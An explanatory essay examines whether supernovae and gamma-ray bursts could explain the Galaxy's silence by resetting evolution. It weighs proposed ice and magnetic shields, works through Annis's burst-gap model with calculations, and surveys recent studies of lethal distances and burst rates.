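The shield works well against gamma rays. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so cutting it to a tenth has the same effect as moving the source 3.2 times farther away. A supernova at 10 parsecs would act like one at 32, beyond the 20 parsecs within which Thomas and Yelland consider supernovae dangerous. Only supernovae closer than about 6 parsecs would still be a threat, and these make up about 3 percent of the dangerous ones if the stars are spread evenly. A gamma-ray burst 2 kiloparsecs away that would have delivered 100 kilojoules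 per square metre would deliver 10.

Cosmic rays are much harder to stop. Ćirković and Vukotić estimate that the same shield would reduce them "by a factor of a few", but do not show how they got this figure. A column of ice 32 centimetres thick has a mass of about 32 grams per square centimetre. Earth's atmosphere has 1,030, so the shield would add only about 3 percent to the protection people on the ground already have. A fast proton crosses, on average, about 83 grams per square centimetre of water before it hits a nucleus, so about two-thirds of the protons would pass through the shield without hitting a nucleus. Even if every collision removed a proton, the flux would fall only by a factor of 1.5.

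The ice would also deflect the protons it did not stop. At 1 GeV (a thousand MeV), the typical deflection is about half a degree, which would make most of them miss Earth if the shield were millions of kilometres away. "A factor of a few" could therefore be right, or even too low, if the protons arrived in a parallel beam and travelled straight from the shield to Earth.

They almost certainly would not. The paper states that GeV cosmic rays travel about a kiloparsec before the Galaxy's magnetic field deflects them significantly. A formula that Lingam and Loeb give for their own shield makes it possible to check this. The radius of the circle in which a magnetic field bends a fast proton is

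r = E / (eB)

where E is the proton's energy, e is its electric charge and B is the strength of the field. In a field of 3 microgauss, which is typical of the Galaxy, a 1 GeV proton circles with a radius of about 11 million kilometres. That is less than a tenth of the distance from Earth to the Sun, and about three billion times smaller than a kiloparsec. The claim would hold only for protons with billions of times more energy, or for a jet dense enough to push the Galaxy's field aside.

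Most cosmic rays from an explosion would reach the Solar System from many directions, so a shield on one side of Earth would miss nearly all of them, whatever its thickness. Because the shield can stop gamma rays but not these particles, it would help little if a civilization without a forecast endured the gamma rays and then deployed the shield for the particles that follow, as one Centauri Dreams reader suggested. Ćirković and Vukotić concede in their conclusion that high-energy cosmic-ray jets remain an "unclear and potentially troubling" problem.

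### Could magnetic fields do better?

Ćirković and Vukotić hope that the fields controlling the swarm could also deflect cosmic rays, but they don't say how strong these fields would be. Lingam and Loeb's design for protection against solar storms shows what deflection involves. Their loop of copper wire would stand 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun, and carry a current of about 22,000 amperes. Its field would bend the particles' paths only slightly, but enough over that distance for them to miss the planet. The wire would use about a terawatt, a tenth of the world's power consumption by their estimate, and would heat up to somewhat above copper's melting point. They suggest using a superconductor to reduce the power. The loop would also be weak against particles travelling along its axis, so it might need more loops inside it.

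A civilization would have good reason to build this shield first. Lingam and Loeb cite a 10 percent chance per decade of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, whereas the average wait for a nearby supernova is hundreds of millions of years. But the loop, like the ice, protects only against particles from one direction. It works for solar storms because Earth is close to the source. Lingam and Loeb also mention strengthening the planet's own magnetic field, or creating a ring-shaped region around the planet that charged particles cannot enter. Either would work better against scattered cosmic rays than a field around a distant swarm would.

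The electric fields proposed for moving the ice look even less promising. Lingam and Loeb, discussing spacecraft protection, cite the objections that a charged shield strongly attracts electrons while repelling positive particles, and needs a lot of power.

### Protecting people or protecting the biosphere

A civilization that only wants its people to survive has much simpler options, such as the soil, sunblock and window shades mentioned earlier. It would not need a forecast, because most of the ultraviolet damage comes in the years after the flash, which leaves time to respond. People could grow crops under glass, which blocks most of the harmful ultraviolet.

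Commenters on Centauri Dreams made the related point that shielding the population takes much less material than blocking one star from far away. A shelter also protects against threats from every other direction. Another reader imagined an underground civilization on Mars that could support itself through a wide range of disasters, given enough energy. People would still need deep mines to shelter from an intense cosmic-ray jet of the kind Dar and colleagues proposed, but the swarm might not stop such a jet either, so this is a weak argument for building the swarm.

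The best case for a planetary shield is that forests, plankton and wild animals cannot move indoors, so they would still need the swarm. In the forum thread, stevebowers reached much the same view, saying that thin shields would be useless against cosmic rays but could spare a biosphere the worst effects and make its recovery more certain.

Settlements in space have no atmosphere to protect them. Ćirković and Vukotić propose shielding exposed habitats with small swarms, which might be cheaper than moving the habitats behind Jupiter or Neptune. A habitat with a radius of one kilometre would need about a million tons of ice for the same tenfold reduction, less than a hundred-millionth of what Earth would need. The ice could travel alongside the habitat or form a layer on its hull, so it would not need separate engines to stay in line.

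## If civilizations can survive, is the reset explanation weaker or stronger?

The reset explanation relies on supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, so it may be weaker if civilizations can survive them. That depends on what the explosions have to do for the explanation to work.

### Destroying civilizations or preventing them

If explosions destroy civilizations as well as forests, the reset explanation can easily account for a civilization that arose early, because a later burst would have wiped it out. But the burst would have to kill everyone in a civilization spread over thousands of stars, when even people on a single planet could probably survive by sheltering under soil and growing crops in greenhouses. If any kind of protection works, this version of the explanation fails.

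Alternatively, the explosions only keep intelligence from evolving. They affect animals long before anyone could build a shield, so the survival of advanced civilizations doesn't weaken the explanation. The explanation even includes their survival, because once resets become rare, civilizations that can survive the remaining ones will fill the Galaxy and stay.

Ćirković and Vukotić mean the version of the reset explanation in which explosions act before intelligence exists. They write that explosions may have prevented life from emerging in the Galaxy's distant past, and they assume that advanced societies will make themselves safe from that threat. They allow that explosions may be "not truly existential risks" for such societies. They therefore want a cut-off or threshold, because without one a later burst could empty the Galaxy again and the phase transition would not last.

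But the threshold explains more about the Galaxy's future than about its present silence. If civilizations never became immune, the Galaxy would be at least as quiet as it is now. Immunity makes the silence harder to explain, because once an early civilization is immune, no later burst can remove it.

### Does anyone need the shield?

A young civilization is unlikely to meet an explosion before it can protect itself. At Annis's present rate of one burst every 220 million years, the chance of a burst in its first 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. With 2.5 dangerous supernovae every billion years, the chance of a supernova in that time is 1 in 40,000. Ćirković and Vukotić call the risk over the next century negligible and smaller than that of other global catastrophes.

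Spreading out would soon protect a civilization from supernovae. A supernova that is dangerous within 20 parsecs (65 light-years) can't harm both of two settlements more than 130 light-years apart. At Annis's pace of one light-year every thousand years, settlers would cover that distance in 130,000 years. The chance of a dangerous supernova near home in that time is about 1 in 3,000.

Distance would not protect settlements from a burst that was lethal throughout the Galaxy, so each would need its own protection. But settlements on airless worlds have no ozone to lose and would need thick walls anyway. A civilization could therefore become immune without an ice swarm, and nearly all civilizations would have time to do so. This makes the threshold that Ćirković and Vukotić need easier to reach than their proposal suggests.

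### One early escape is enough

If nearly every civilization survives, the explanation has to rule out even one early civilization, since one is enough to fill the Galaxy. In Annis's model every burst hits every planet, so all planets share the same quiet gaps. His figures give the number of gaps to expect for any length. Each burst has a chance of exp(−rT) of being followed by T years without another, where r is the burst rate at the time. Adding up these chances over the Galaxy's history gives

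N = (τ/T) exp(−r₁T)

Here N is the expected number of gaps, T is the time that evolution needs, τ is Annis's 2.5 billion years, and r₁ is the burst rate at the latest date a gap may begin. If gaps may begin at any time up to now, r₁ is one burst per 220 million years. With T = 200 million years, N is 12.5 × 0.40, or about five. Two billion years ago the rate was about one burst per 99 million years, so between one and two of the five gaps should have begun before then.

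| Time evolution needs | Expected gaps so far | Gaps that began over 2 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 16 | 9 |
| 200 million years | 5 | 1.7 |
| 400 million years | 1 | 0.1 |
| 600 million years | 0.3 | 0.01 |

(The formula treats the burst rate as constant during each gap, which makes the smallest figures somewhat too low.)

If intelligence takes 200 million years to evolve, as Annis assumed, the chance that no long enough gap began over two billion years ago is only about 1 in 5. The explanation works better with 400 million years, a figure he rejected as an overestimate, but then we should expect only one long enough gap in the whole history of the Galaxy. At 600 million years, we should expect none, and a planet today would have only about a 1 in 15 chance of a gap that long. The phase-transition hypothesis requires intelligence to be arising in many places at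 once now, and that would not yet be happening. A longer evolution time thus makes both early civilizations and our own less likely.

The relevant time is also how long intelligence takes to arise on the fastest planet, not on a typical one. In the 2008 simulation, a tenth of planets would need less than 200 million years to produce intelligence. If a few could do it in 100 million, the top row of the table applies, with nine early gaps. Lineweaver estimates that Earth-like planets are on average nearly two billion years older than Earth, so many should have been old enough for intelligence to arise in those gaps.

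### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (1999), in *Re*, a mailing-list post, called bursts a plausible part of the "great filter", his name for whatever keeps dead matter from becoming expanding, lasting life. He ruled out bursts as the whole filter and asked how large a part of it they could be. He argued that if life began quickly almost everywhere and civilizations spread at a tenth of light speed, they would have colonized most of the universe by now, even with bursts. He suggested that a simulation could settle the question.

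Ćirković and Vukotić's 2008 work offers two replies. One is that bursts represent any large-scale reset mechanism, so other kinds of reset could fill some of the gaps. If other events doubled the total rate of resets, the expected number of gaps that began over two billion years ago would fall from 1.7 to 0.2. But civilizations would then have to survive those events too, and a cloud of ice would not protect them from, for example, a change of climate as their planetary system crossed a spiral arm.

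Their other reply is that similar nearby galaxies have had roughly parallel histories, so we should not expect to see old civilizations there either. But parallel histories make the galaxies alike only on average. Bursts in one galaxy do not affect another, so each galaxy has its own chance of an early gap between bursts.

This makes other galaxies a much harder test for Annis's model than our own. Hanson pointed to another paper in the same journal issue, in which Annis looked for civilizations that use most of their galaxy's starlight. Such a galaxy would look too dim for its size and the speeds of its stars, and Annis found none among 137. If his burst model applied to all of them, about 110 should have had a gap of 200 million years that began over two billion years ago. For a gap of 400 million years the number falls to about 14, and for 600 million to about one. A civilization might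 fill a galaxy without taking most of its light, so this does not refute the model. But a defender of the model has to explain why so many galaxies with early gaps show no sign of a civilization using most of their light.

Hanson also objected that a few seconds of gamma rays, a tenth as strong as sunlight, would not directly harm life in the sea, under rocks or on the far side of a planet. The worldwide ozone loss modelled by Thomas and colleagues is a partial answer, but the burst they modelled delivered far more energy than Annis's would from the Galactic centre. Hanson added that such a burst would not kill a spacefaring civilization, but Annis had assumed the same thing, and it is an objection only if the explosions have to destroy civilizations.

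His remaining objection was that the model treats the time needed on land as independent of how far life in the sea has evolved. If sea creatures keep evolving between bursts, their descendants might produce intelligence on land faster after each reset. That would shorten T, and the table shows how quickly the number of early gaps grows as T gets shorter.

### How much damage counts as a reset?

All these calculations assume that the explosions send evolution back to an early stage. Christoudias and colleagues tested the effect of a supernova about 50 parsecs away by raising cosmic rays a hundredfold in a detailed model of the atmosphere. Global ozone fell by about 10 percent, compared with the 5 or 6 percent that human-made chemicals have destroyed. The loss reached about 30 percent in places near the poles, where Earth's magnetic field lets in more of the particles. Cosmic rays also set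 off some reactions that produce ozone, which partly offsets the loss. The result was much the same in an atmosphere with only 2 percent oxygen, which early land life may have had.

They concluded that nearby supernovae probably did not cause mass extinctions. This conflicts less than it seems with Thomas and Yelland's lethal distance of 20 parsecs, because a supernova at 50 parsecs is well outside that range. Their gamma-ray test used 10 kilojoules per square metre, a tenth of the fluence that Thomas and colleagues used for a burst. They also left out the direct effects of radiation on living things. They estimated that people would receive about 2 sieverts over a lifetime, which could kill many mammals if received all at once.

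*Sharp Rise in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (Shchepkin, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2024) treats direct radiation as the main danger. Earlier models let cosmic rays spread out gradually from the supernova. In this paper's model, the number of cosmic rays jumps when the shock wave crosses the Solar System, then stays high for hundreds to hundreds of thousands of years. Particles from the resulting showers in the atmosphere reach 70 to 100 metres down in water. The paper estimates a lethal distance of about 18 parsecs for a typical supernova. The lowest dose it counts as lethal, 30 rad a year or about 125 times the natural background, is based on damage to the human immune system. Insects and microbes can survive far more, so even a supernova at that distance might leave much of the biosphere alive.

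At the other extreme, *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (Barnes, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) counted only events that kill all life on a planet. It added supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, quasars and close encounters between stars to EAGLE, a large simulation of galaxy formation. A supernova had to be within 0.3 parsecs to sterilize a planet, and a burst within 12. Only about 0.1 percent of stars in a galaxy like ours had ever been through such an event.

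The reset explanation needs only complex life to die, so it may still hold. The volume around a supernova grows with the cube of the distance, so raising the dangerous distance from 0.3 parsecs to 20 multiplies the number of dangerous supernovae by about 300,000. For a galaxy like ours, the rate Barnes and colleagues give then rises from one per planet every 100 trillion years to about three per billion years. This is close to the 2.5 per billion years that *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* gives for Earth's surroundings. The studies therefore largely agree on how often stars explode near planets, but differ on how close an explosion has to be to matter.

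The census suggests that supernovae could have caused one or both of the mass extinctions in the late Ordovician and late Devonian, 445 and 372 million years ago. If a supernova did cause the Ordovician extinction, it killed about 85 percent of marine species, but as Barnes and colleagues point out, biodiversity recovered in about 10 million years, and intelligence later evolved. If each burst set evolution back 10 million years, one every 220 million years would slow it by about 5 percent. Even five billion years ago, with a burst every 30 million years, the setbacks would have taken up only about a third of the time.

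Ćirković and Vukotić reply with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that mass extinctions can undo patterns that evolution has built up in normal times. The number of species may recover even though the lineage that was leading to intelligence has died out. That is possible, but an extinction can also make it easier for intelligence to evolve. Annis thought that dinosaurs' brains had kept them from evolving intelligence, and mammals took over only after most dinosaurs died out. To count as resets in Annis's sense, bursts must nearly always do much more harm than the Ordovician extinction did.

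### Why the resets have to be shared

Supernovae are frequent enough to threaten individual planets, but each one affects very few. A circle 20 parsecs in radius covers less than two millionths of the Galaxy's disc. Pyne, Banyal and colleagues (2024), in *The 10 pc Neighborhood of Habitable Zone Exoplanetary Systems*, checked the surroundings of 84 nearby stars with planets at a suitable distance for liquid water. They found that only two had a neighbouring star within 10 parsecs that was massive enough to explode.

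Different supernovae hit different planets, so some planets will always escape by chance. At the present local rate, about 6 in 10 would go 200 million years without a dangerous supernova. The rate would have to be about 40 times higher before fewer than one in a billion went that long. If civilizations can survive and spread, a few such planets are enough to weaken the reset explanation.

That is why the explanation relies on gamma-ray bursts, which can do harm much farther away. The distance depends on the kind of harm. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* uses 1 kiloparsec, and Barnes and colleagues cite work that puts the reach at 20 to 50 kiloparsecs for an extinction like the Ordovician one. Their own limit is only 12 parsecs because they require a million times the fluence that would badly damage the ozone layer. With the energy and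 beam they assume, a burst would deliver that ozone-damaging fluence, 100 kilojoules per square metre, at about 12 kiloparsecs.

The rates are uncertain too. Barnes and colleagues cite a calculation by Piran and Jimenez that gives a 50 percent chance of at least one burst dangerous to Earth in the last 500 million years. That is an average of one every 720 million years, less than a third of Annis's rate. They also cite a simulation in which some high-energy event had irradiated 18 percent of today's stars in the last 260 million years. The other 82 percent would have had a quiet period longer than Annis's 200 million years. One part of his model is well supported. Bursts come mostly from stars poor in heavy elements, and these become rarer as a galaxy ages.

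Barnes and colleagues assume that a burst's two jets cover only 1/1,600 of the sky, so even a burst that could do harm right across the Galaxy would miss almost every planet in it. Planets in different directions therefore don't share the same bursts. The narrow jets don't make bursts any rarer for a given planet, because Annis counted the bursts that astronomers see, which are the ones pointing at Earth. For each of those, about 1,600 others pointed elsewhere.

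Narrow beams change what Annis's result means. The 1 in 600 chance of a 200-million-year gap between bursts five billion years ago applies to the whole Galaxy only if every burst hits every planet. If the beams are narrow, about 1 in 600 planets had such a gap, or more than 1,500 of every million that had land animals. A civilization from any of them would have had billions of years to reach us.

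A mechanism that struck the whole Galaxy at once would avoid this problem, but the other candidates do not clearly avoid it. Quasars, the bright centres of galaxies whose black holes are swallowing gas, can strip the air from planets over a wide region. In the EAGLE study they did this to between 5 and 30 percent of planets in galaxies at least as massive as ours, which Barnes and colleagues suspect is an overestimate. Even so, most planets escaped, and life could not start again on those that lost their air. Crossing a spiral arm might reset life on a planet, but planetary systems reach the arm at different times.
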